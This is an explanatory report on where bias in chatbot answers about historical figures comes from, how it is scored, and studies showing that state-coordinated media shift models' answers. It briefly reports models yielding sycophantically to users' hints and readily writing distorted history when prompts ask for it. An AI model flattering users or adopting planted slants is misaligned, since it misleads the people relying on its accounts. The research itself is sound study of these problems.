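# Bias in chatbot answers about historical figures: where it comes from and how it can be corrected

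## How a chatbot produces an answer about a historical figure

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on an enormous collection of documents. The model produces text one piece at a time. Many people now ask chatbots questions about the past that they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia.

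Bias here means a recurring slant in a chatbot's answers, not a one-off mistake. A chatbot may regularly describe one ruler more kindly than another with a similar record, or credit the same inventor regardless of the evidence for his rivals. Historians do this in their books too, but a chatbot's answer depends on several stages of engineering. Different people run these stages for different reasons, and bias can enter at any stage.

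The question "Who invented the radio?" passes through all of these stages. On 7 May 1895, the Russian physicist Alexander Popov showed a radio wave receiver to a learned society in St Petersburg. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian, patented and demonstrated a wireless telegraphy system in 1896 and received a Nobel Prize in 1909. Most people outside Russia have heard only of Marconi, but Russia credits Popov and celebrates 7 May as Radio Day.

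### One question, step by step

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers the documents, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Training lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole collection, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and no part of the procedure checks whether the text is accurate. Suppose a hundred documents contain the words "the inventor of radio was", and ninety continue with Marconi and ten with Popov.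 A model that fitted those documents exactly would give Marconi a probability of 0.9 and Popov 0.1.

Real models go beyond simple counts by using the surrounding text, so a question in Russian, or one that mentions St Petersburg, can shift the odds. The mix of training documents still sets the starting point, and the developer controls that mix. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites research on how web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, can over-represent older, well-linked institutional sources in English. Pages collected this way would presumably mention Marconi much more often than Popov. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's training text runs to more than ten trillion tokens in many languages, "with strong English coverage". Data curation then removes some documents and gives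 others more weight. Earlier models also generate some of the text. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, so an old model's habit of naming only Marconi could pass to its successor through the training data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly continues text. Given "Who invented the radio?", it may answer or add more quiz questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers. People or software then score or compare alternative answers, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Anthropic says its training data includes data from paid contractors and users who have opted in, as well as material the company generates itself.

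The people who train a chatbot can affect Popov's standing without having an opinion about him. If the scorers reward short, confident replies, the model will tend to name one man, usually Marconi. If they reward replies that acknowledge disputes, the same base model will tend to name several claimants. A developer can also target a subject directly by writing example answers that follow an approved line about a leader or a massacre.

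The model next receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer supplies before each conversation and that does not change the model's training. The model is more likely to give a single name if told to be brief, and a list if told to set out all sides of a controversy. The developer can change the answers within a day by rewriting the prompt.

Many chatbots can also search before they answer, which is called retrieval. Software turns the user's question into a query, a search engine returns a ranked list of documents, and the system gives the model the text of the first few along with the question. The ranking matters a great deal when sources disagree. For example, a model that stuck to the top result would give a different answer about who invented radio depending on which of three pages ranked first. One entry from EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases,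 credits Popov with "his invention of the radio in 1895". Another EBSCO entry says Popov and Marconi invented the wireless telegraph independently and describes Popov's share as largely obscure. Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Popov* (2021) says nearly everyone is wrong to call Marconi the inventor, since his Nobel Prize was for the "development" of radio, and the English credit Oliver Lodge while many Americans favour Nikola Tesla.

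The last step is choosing the words. For each token, the model gives every candidate a probability, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted draw. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier candidates. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, Popov keeps his 10 per cent probability from the example above. At T = 0.7 it drops to about 4 per cent, and as T approaches zero so does his probability, although the model's weights stay the same. Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so an answer that opens with Marconi tends to stay with him. Many recent models write working notes before they reply, which leaves room to bring in a rival, but they generate the notes by the same process. In practice, most answers to this question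 run to a paragraph and mention more than one man, so the bias shows in who comes first and who is left out.

### Four faults

A false statement is a claim about a person that the historical record contradicts. It would be false, for example, to say that Popov shared Marconi's Nobel Prize, since Popov died in January 1906, three years before the award. Chatbots are most likely to make false statements about little-documented people, because the training text contains so little about them.

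A description is slanted if it is more favourable or more hostile than the standard it is compared with, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes, and trade across Asia grew under the empire he founded, but his armies also destroyed cities and killed great numbers of their inhabitants. An accurate description could still be slanted by emphasising either the achievements or the destruction.

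Omission means leaving out or softening a central fact. A biography of Leopold II of Belgium that doesn't mention forced labour and mass death in the Congo under his rule is a clear example. The case of Marconi, who joined Mussolini's National Fascist Party in 1923, is less clear. A biography that leaves this out is incomplete, but a four-sentence answer about the origins of radio arguably isn't.

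Visibility is how often answers name a person when the question could properly bring them up. One answer that omits Popov proves little, because the fault shows only across many answers. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found his name in 85 per cent of answers when they asked about radio in Russian and in 48 per cent when they asked in other languages.

### Settled facts and contested judgements

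These faults need to be measured in different ways. A good reference work is usually enough to identify a false statement, though even checking a birth date takes some care. Popov was born on 16 March 1859 by the modern calendar and 4 March by the one Russia then used, so a scorer who accepts only one of these dates will wrongly mark the other as an error.

Credit for an invention is harder to judge, because people can have all the dates right and still disagree about who deserves it. Accounts of Popov's demonstration differ in emphasis. Physics Today describes a device for detecting the radio noise from lightning, and quotes Popov's hope that it would be used for signalling over great distances once somebody had invented a more powerful generator of the waves. According to a plaque from the engineers' association IEEE, reproduced in ETHW's *Popov's Contribution to the Development of Wireless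 Communication, 1895*, he also showed on the same day that signals could pass over up to 64 metres. The plaque uses the phrase "a significant contribution" rather than "invention". The dispute over who invented radio is also about whether radio means a receiver, a message sent and received, or a system that others could use. A scorer who marks "Marconi" right and "Popov" wrong is measuring agreement with one tradition. A fairer test is whether the answer reports the dispute and describes each man's work correctly.

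There is no reference answer for a verdict on a conqueror, only other verdicts to compare it with. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how 19 language models described nearly 4,000 political figures. They deliberately did not judge which models were neutral, and they cite philosophers who consider ideological neutrality an ill-posed idea. Their method can show that two models differ about a person, but not which is nearer the truth. A developer who wants to "correct" a slant first has to say which view to correct it towards.

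Omission and visibility fall in between. To score omission, somebody must list the central facts before seeing the answers, so that the answers don't influence the list. To score visibility, somebody must list who has a fair claim to a mention, then question the chatbot enough times to count how often each person appears. Both lists rest on judgement, but checking answers against them is fairly mechanical.

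### Why the cause is hard to see from outside

Suppose a chatbot names Marconi and leaves out Popov ten times out of ten. A user can often turn off search. A researcher can often use the model through a programming interface, without the consumer product's system prompt, as Guey and colleagues did, and can vary the temperature. If Popov is still missing, the cause is in the weights. It cannot be traced further, because pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights, and the finished model has no record of which document or scorer changed them. Guey and colleagues thought the language gap might come only from which names and inventions appear together in each language's training text, but they could not measure that text.

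Companies' own publications do not fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred items of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the team had rewritten most of the items and made several stricter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points on the 34 items about data, computing power, methods and other resources.

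California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but the early ones give little detail. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories such as publicly available data and data from partners. The European rules are more specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template requires a large company to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it has scraped. In the corresponding box for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes kinds of site, including academic repositories, government resources and region-specific portals, but names no domains. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. A historian cannot tell from this how much Russian writing on Popov the model was trained on.

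Orr argues that a fuller list would still fall short, because it would show what a dataset contains but not why the developer chose it. Models with freely downloadable weights do not solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

A few research models are released with their training text and with copies saved during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 such copies, mostly of small models, for social stereotypes. In one model with a billion weights, the stereotypes became established within roughly the first 7 per cent of pretraining. They were stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together in the training text more often than chance would predict, and post-training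 changed them little. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* also suggests that biases form mainly during pretraining.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers swapped the post-training examples of two families of models and examined the models' cognitive biases (human-like errors in reasoning). The models' biases were still more similar to those of models with the same pretraining than to those of models with the same post-training examples.

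The tendency to go along with a hint, as when a user writes "it was Popov, wasn't it?", has a different origin. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never gave way to such hints, and that post-training amplified the internal trace of the tendency three- to fivefold. The evidence comes from one line of models. Pretraining and post-training are also not fully separate, since the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it.

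None of this work concerned historical figures, so it remains unclear which stage causes which fault in answers about them, and whether a remedy must act at that same stage. Developers can change the training text, supply sources through retrieval, or run further post-training on feedback. Yahia and colleagues conclude that stereotypes have to be treated during pretraining to be treated effectively. But they examined the models' existing post-training and did not test post-training aimed at stereotypes, so their results leave open whether it would work. Retrieval may also correct a fault that began in pretraining, such as a wrong birth date, by supplying a correct page. Popov's absence could be harder to correct, because a search for the inventor of radio may return pages about Marconi, and a reader who has never heard of Popov has no reason to look further.

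## How answers about historical figures are scored

Researchers test a remedy by scoring a chatbot's answers with and without it, often thousands at a time. Most scoring methods count false statements. Omissions and slant are harder to count, and a badly biased biography can score well if the method misses them.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a method that much later work on long answers builds on. They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each, and looked for every one in English Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed right and wrong. The score of an answer is a simple fraction:

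score = claims the source supports ÷ claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write.

Suppose a chatbot's biography of Leopold II of Belgium splits into 20 claims, and Wikipedia supports 17 of them. The score is 17/20, or 85 per cent. One of the 17 concerns the mass deaths in the Congo. If the chatbot replaces that claim with a true one about the parks Leopold laid out in Brussels, the score is still 85 per cent. If it also drops the three unsupported claims, the score rises to 100 per cent, even though the biography no longer mentions the deaths in the Congo.

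Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure what an answer leaves out. In their example about Mary I of England, every statement may be correct, but the answer never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Their formula gives every claim equal weight and does not penalize declining to answer, so they advise reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims alongside the score. They also assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, so the formula cannot score verdicts on a ruler.

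"Supported" also differs from "true". Min and colleagues rechecked 30 rejected claims from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong in one case, and the annotators had made a mistake in three others, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. For example, Perplexity correctly said that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, but only the newspaper's page mentioned it.

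Checking by hand cost about $4 a biography, so the team automated it. One language model splits the answer into claims, a search finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model decides whether they support each claim. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores on average, partly because their errors cancelled out. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual claims, but its errors were mostly false claims it accepted, which raised its average scores. The automated score is therefore better suited to ranking models than to assessing a single biography.

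*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the national leaders of 2015, who are recent politicians rather than long-dead figures. The team requested each biography in nine languages, translated the answers into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. GPT-4 averaged 63 per cent in Spanish, 62 in English and 49 in both Chinese and Korean. The team concluded that the models were more accurate about North America and Europe, but the gaps were small. In English, biographies of African and European leaders both scored 61 per cent, against 63 for leaders from the Americas.

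GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem with the reference source remains. English Wikipedia was the fullest source available. For people with long Korean articles, the Korean text averaged about 1,500 words in translation and the English article about 5,100. But the method counts a true statement as an error if it appears only in Korean sources, which may explain part of Korean's low score. Vague answers also score well. Shafayat and colleagues point out that "attended a renowned university" earns as much credit as "attended MIT".

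An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a test that uses deceptive accounts built from true statements, which scorers that check one claim at a time struggle to detect. For example, it is true that Archbishop Cranmer annulled Henry VIII's first marriage and that Henry married Anne Boleyn. Stated in that order, these facts suggest that Henry was free to remarry, but the wedding took place about four months before the annulment. In the paper, checking the order of events as well as each claim improved detection by more than 8 per cent.

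Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, automate the list of central facts needed to score omission. Software retrieves documents about the subject and extracts facts from them. A model judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the subject. The two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, combine into a weight:

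weighted recall = total weight of the facts the answer covers ÷ total weight of all the facts on the list

For Leopold, the list might hold three facts with a weight of 1 (his reign, his personal rule over the Congo, and the forced labour and deaths there), one with a weight of 0.5 (his father was king before him) and one with a weight of 0.25 (the parks). An answer that leaves out only the forced labour and deaths covers 2.75 of 3.75, or 73 per cent. One that leaves out only the parks gets 93 per cent. Without weights, both would get 80 per cent. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) makes the same case with the planets, noting that ordinary scoring penalises an answer as much for omitting that Venus is a planet as for omitting that there are eight planets.

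Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision, the share of claims that are supported, than on recall, but their results are mixed. On a set of general long-form questions, GPT-4o-mini had 39 per cent precision and 43 per cent recall. On biographies, none of the six models exceeded 15 per cent on either measure. Min and colleagues had found 58 per cent precision for the much older ChatGPT on the same 183 people, so the evidence Jafari and colleagues retrieved was probably too limited to confirm many true claims. The method also misses facts that are absent from the retrieved documents, so if the pages about Leopold don't mention the Congo deaths, the list won't include them.

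### Short questions with one answer

A quicker test uses questions that each have one short, indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of such questions called SimpleQA. A model judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google produced *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, because the original contained wrong answer keys and leaned towards certain topics.

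Scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5 per cent on the cleaned-up set for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 per cent for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is a harder current test. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on it, at 79 per cent. The test also has a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, declines 38 and gets 2 wrong, its rate is 2/40, or 5 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. The most accurate model can differ from the one with the lowest hallucination rate because some models guess more readily than others.

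Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI also runs the cleaned-up Google test. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Since August 2026 Epoch AI has told models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and refusals have fallen below 1 per cent on average, so its older and newer scores are not comparable. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. A chatbot that starts guessing birth dates when it used to decline may look more knowledgeable without having learned anything.

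These tests cover little history. Epoch AI classifies 5 per cent of the questions, about 50, as history, though a fifth of all the answers are people's names. The headline scores from Artificial Analysis combine the humanities and social sciences with business, law, health, science and software.

The format also rules out most of what historians argue about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test that accepts only short, stable answers found in Wikipedia. A question about the year of Popov's demonstration would qualify, but one about who invented the radio should not. A high score shows that a model can recall many names and dates, but it gives almost no indication of how the model would describe Leopold's reign.

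### Comparing an answer with two accounts

Slant can be scored without a reference account, for example by having a model describe a leader and then rate the description, as Buyl and colleagues did. But checking whether an answer follows a particular distortion requires writing that distortion down. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* for 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, pairs a factual account of each event, based on mainstream scholarship, with a distorted one that a government or political movement has promoted. For the 1957 nuclear accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, the factual account describes an exploding waste tank, contaminated villages and a cover-up, while the distorted one describes a small industrial accident and treats reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies.

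The team turned every event into requests in 11 formats:

- a plain question, a fact check and a structured data record
- a textbook chapter, a museum label and a policy brief
- a newspaper article, a correction to a newspaper draft and a social media post
- a commemorative speech and a pair of debate arguments

The test sent 5,500 requests to five mid-sized models from the United States, China and France. Three judge models compared each answer with a factual and a distorted account, and decided by majority whether it was closer to the factual one. They graded failed answers on a four-point scale: 1 for presenting the distortion as truth, 2 for omitting or softening facts, 3 for treating both accounts as equally valid, and 4 for admitting the core facts with minor faults.

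Depending on the model, 10.6 to 31.6 per cent of answers to neutral requests failed. Only 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of the failures endorsed the distorted account outright. Omission was the most common failure overall, making up 54.5 per cent of gpt-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6 per cent of all its answers. A typical answer of this kind might call a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Ortu and colleagues' figures show that Grok-3-mini more often gave the two accounts equal standing, although they describe omission as the dominant failure in every model.

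Results also varied by format. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches failed most often, while fact checks, data records and textbook chapters did best. Some of these failures came from the request itself. A social media post had to fit into 280 characters, and a debate request called for arguments on both sides, yet the answer failed unless it presented the factual account as the stronger one. A fair comparison between two historical figures would need answers of the same length and format.

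The team then rewrote the requests to push for the distorted account, for instance by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against "false accusations". The failure rate rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent. This measures how readily a model follows a slanted instruction, not how slanted its answers to neutral questions are. It still matters, because a developer could put a similar instruction in a system prompt, where users would not see it.

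### How far the judges disagree

The judges often disagreed about the same answers. For gpt-4.1-mini, one judge failed 8.3 per cent of the answers to neutral requests and another failed 28.2 per cent. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge did not place closer to the factual account.

| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5-nano | Judge: Qwen3-235B | Judge: Gemma-3-27B | Majority | Majority, distortion requested |
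|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 16.0 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 17.2 | 8.3 | 28.2 | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.7 | 18.5 | 33.4 | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 96.9 |

In tests by Ortu and colleagues, the choice of judge changed which models seemed best at resisting requests that pushed the distortion. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-235B gave gpt-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the lowest failure rates of the five models on these requests, while Gemma gave the same two the highest. Ortu and colleagues argue that the choice of judge changes the absolute figures but not the comparison between models, which is roughly right only for neutral requests, where all three judges put Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last.

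The judges agreed on pass or fail 78 per cent of the time. Judges who passed answers at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed about 65 per cent of the time. The judges gave the same grade on the four-point scale 59 per cent of the time, so the breakdown into omission and false balance is less reliable than the overall failure rates.

As a check on the judges, five graduate students in language technology scored 30 of the answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the students' majority 86 per cent of the time, which was higher than the agreement among individual students. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the judges because a majority vote varies less than one person's scores. None of the students was recruited as a historian, and 30 answers is a very small sample for a study of this size.

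The judges' instructions also make the test one-sided. An answer fails if it understates the scale of an atrocity, but it passes if it gives casualty figures higher than the reference, as long as they reflect the atrocity's severity. An answer that is unfairly hostile to a government could therefore pass. This would be a serious gap in scoring biographies, which can be slanted for or against their subjects.

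HistoricalMisinfo has other limits as evidence about historical figures. Its entries are events rather than people, and over half date from 1945 to 1990. An answer about Stalin's campaigns against Jewish intellectuals covers part of what a biography of Stalin should contain, but doesn't show how the model would portray his life as a whole. Seven countries supply 84 per cent of the entries: China, Russia (with the Soviet Union), Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines. Iran has the highest failure rate, 53 per cent, but that figure comes from a single event. The five models tested were well behind the best available in 2026.

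No professional historian helped curate the entries, and some needed one. A published sample entry dates Guinea's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 in its title but to 1968 in its factual account. The models' failure rate is 38 per cent for Guinea and 11 per cent for Germany. This may be because the models contain little information about Guinea, but weaker reference accounts could also contribute.

### Matching the test to the remedy

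A score measures how good an answer is, but to show that a remedy improved the answers, researchers have to compare two versions of a system that are identical except for the remedy.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot also requires enough answers. If a fault appears in about 14 per cent of answers, the measured difference is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way with 100 answers from each version, and by about 3 points with 1,000 each. The answers should cover many people, because ten answers about Leopold tend to share the same faults. Using the same judge for both versions removes much of the effect of its general strictness, but the choice of judge can still affect the comparison, as Gemma's reversed ranking shows. It is therefore safer to use several judges and hide from them which version wrote each answer.

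Researchers can test data curation by training the same model twice, once with a chosen set of documents, such as everything a government has published about its founder, and once with other text of equal length in their place. Because training involves random choices, they need to repeat it several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. This is very expensive for a large model. Researchers can use small models or add the documents late in training, but they then have to assume that a large model trained from scratch would respond the same way.

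Testing retrieval takes less computing because the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher asks the same question with a page that credits Popov with radio, with one that credits Marconi, with both pages in either order, and with no page. If the answer changes with the page, the documents are influencing it. If Marconi still comes first when the only page credits Popov, what the model learned in training is outweighing the source. Supplying the pages by hand leaves out the search engine, so the researcher also has to let the system search for itself and record whether it finds the page that credits Popov.

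The researcher compares a model's answers before and after post-training, using historical figures left out of the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on corrected answers about Leopold. The model's new answer about Leopold may only repeat the correction, so the researcher checks whether its answers about other colonial rulers improve too. Training a copy on the same number of unrelated examples would show whether any extra training has the same effect. The test should also include rulers the model already described fairly, because a model that has learned to add an atrocity to every biography would give a better answer about Leopold but falsely accuse other rulers.

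## What the training text says about leaders, and experiments that change it

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model twice on different documents, so they have to infer the effect of the training text from several weaker tests. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) reports six linked studies of whether government control of the news changes what chatbots write about that government's leaders. Five of them focus on China.

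The team worked with two sets of Chinese text. One holds about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and carries approved news. The team calls both sets "state-coordinated media", a narrower term than state-controlled media because it covers only text that officials wrote or selected, not everything in the outlets they can direct. Most questions in the six studies concern living leaders and present-day institutions, but some concern Mao Zedong, who died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping, who died in 1997.

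### Scripted wording in the training text

Companies do not publish their training text, so the team searched CulturaX, an open collection of 6.3 trillion tokens in many languages drawn from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with the state-coordinated articles by counting shared runs of five words. The measure, cosine similarity, goes from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). Two documents that each contain 100 different runs and share 20 of them score 0.2, and the team treated scores of 0.2 or more as matches. Two research assistants then read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6 per cent involved copying, and the other 94.8 per cent.

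About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese total. Among documents that name political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword, and the keywords included Mao, Deng and Xi. For documents about football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Documents that match state-coordinated text outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. This ratio overstates the difference because it compares copied wording from anywhere on the web with pages from one site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-coordinated text still matched 12 times as many documents.

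Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. In the Princeton public affairs school's article *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart explains that official wording spreads from newspapers and apps to reposts and ordinary web pages, where it no longer looks official.

A document can match the state text in wording without sharing its opinions. Most matched documents contained only some copied passages, and many were web pages that mixed several items, so a page that mentions Mao may match because of a paragraph about a party meeting. The scripted articles are not biographies, and because they date from 2012 to 2022, they reflect how officials write about Mao now. However, the two sets capture only part of what the Chinese state writes or steers, so the true share of such text is probably higher.

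CulturaX may also differ from the text that OpenAI or Anthropic used. To check, the team picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of the collection. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original. A phrase counted as memorised if the edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change to make the two match, was below 0.4. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

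A model might complete a phrase it hasn't memorised if the phrase has only one natural ending. But in a sample of the collection, the team found that only about 6 per cent of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary ones. The models' training text therefore very probably included the state-coordinated wording, although the test does not measure how much of it was there or whether it affects an answer about Mao.

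### Further pretraining on scripted news

The third study changed the training text directly. The team took Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights and very little Chinese in its training text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
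- ordinary web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, with no state-coordinated text

Each version trained on up to 64,000 documents. The team saved a copy after every 6,400 documents and gave all the copies the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o, acting as judge, then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original Llama 2 after the same post-training. If the extra documents made no difference, the judge should have picked the copy's answers about half the time.

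After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the judge found the new answers more favourable to China's government almost 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. All three sets moved the answers in that direction, so part of the effect comes from adding Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than the matched newspaper articles, which suggests that the script matters as well as the subject. However, the articles were matched only by broad topics such as local politics, so the two sets may have covered different events.

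The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, but the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both called China autocratic. The version trained on unscripted state news said it was not an autocracy and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy. State news did not always produce the more favourable answer, however. When asked whether local elections are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages said yes without reservation, while the version trained on unscripted state news mentioned unfair rules.

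The effect carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share written characters with simplified Chinese, somewhat weaker in Korean, and slight in English. The team repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions.

This is the only one of the six studies that can show cause and effect, but it differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The model trained on the scripted articles last, and documents that come late in training tend to have more influence. Its training data also included little other Chinese text. The 6,400 articles, at no more than 512 tokens each, total at most 3.3 million tokens, and they would presumably have far less influence on a model trained on many billions of Chinese tokens. Waight and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism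 and that they do not know how closely it resembles what companies do.

When the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, all three sets of added documents had a smaller effect. The examples were general instructions, not corrections about China, so even ordinary post-training can weaken a slant that began in pretraining.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so the team looked for a sign that state-coordinated text had influenced one. If such text mainly affects answers in its own language, a question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages. The team translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original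 languages. On average, 75.3 per cent of them chose the answer that GPT-3.5 had written in Chinese. For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

Fourteen of the 70 questions concerned Mao or Deng, including whether each was a dictator and how to evaluate his legacy. This is the closest any of the six studies comes to an audit of historical figures. But the published average covers all 70 questions, 49 of which were about institutions or the political system, so it gives no separate result for either man.

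The team extended the test to four models and six countries, using models instead of people as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

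The fifth study used real questions, because those written by researchers can be artificial. The team took 822 prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team also examined a small sample of chatbot conversations about Chinese politics. People asked for finished text in about half of them, often for school essays or work, and for information or an opinion in about 30 per cent. A slanted account of a leader can therefore end up in a pupil's homework. The team did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

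A gap between languages could have other causes. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese writers may describe China more warmly than English-speaking writers do, even without official direction. The comparison also does not show which answer is more accurate.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden. Most text in each of these languages probably comes from one national media system. Russian did not qualify, so the study does not show how Soviet or Russian sources affect an answer about Popov.

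The team asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. A model judge chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The less press freedom a country had, as measured by a Reporters Without Borders index, the more often the judge chose the national-language answer. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were slightly less so.

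The leaders were contemporary politicians from a list drawn up by GPT-4o, with up to two from the government and two from the opposition in each country. The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text in their language is on the web. Some languages might also produce warmer wording about any subject. To test this, the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages and generally did not find the same link with press freedom.

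Because the models in these studies are now well out of date, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the country comparison on current models, and put the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, the less free the press was, the more favourable the national-language answers tended to be relative to the English ones (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model they tested still wrote more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new models also completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the old ones did. Waight and colleagues did not repeat the further pretraining, so direct evidence of cause still comes only from small models.

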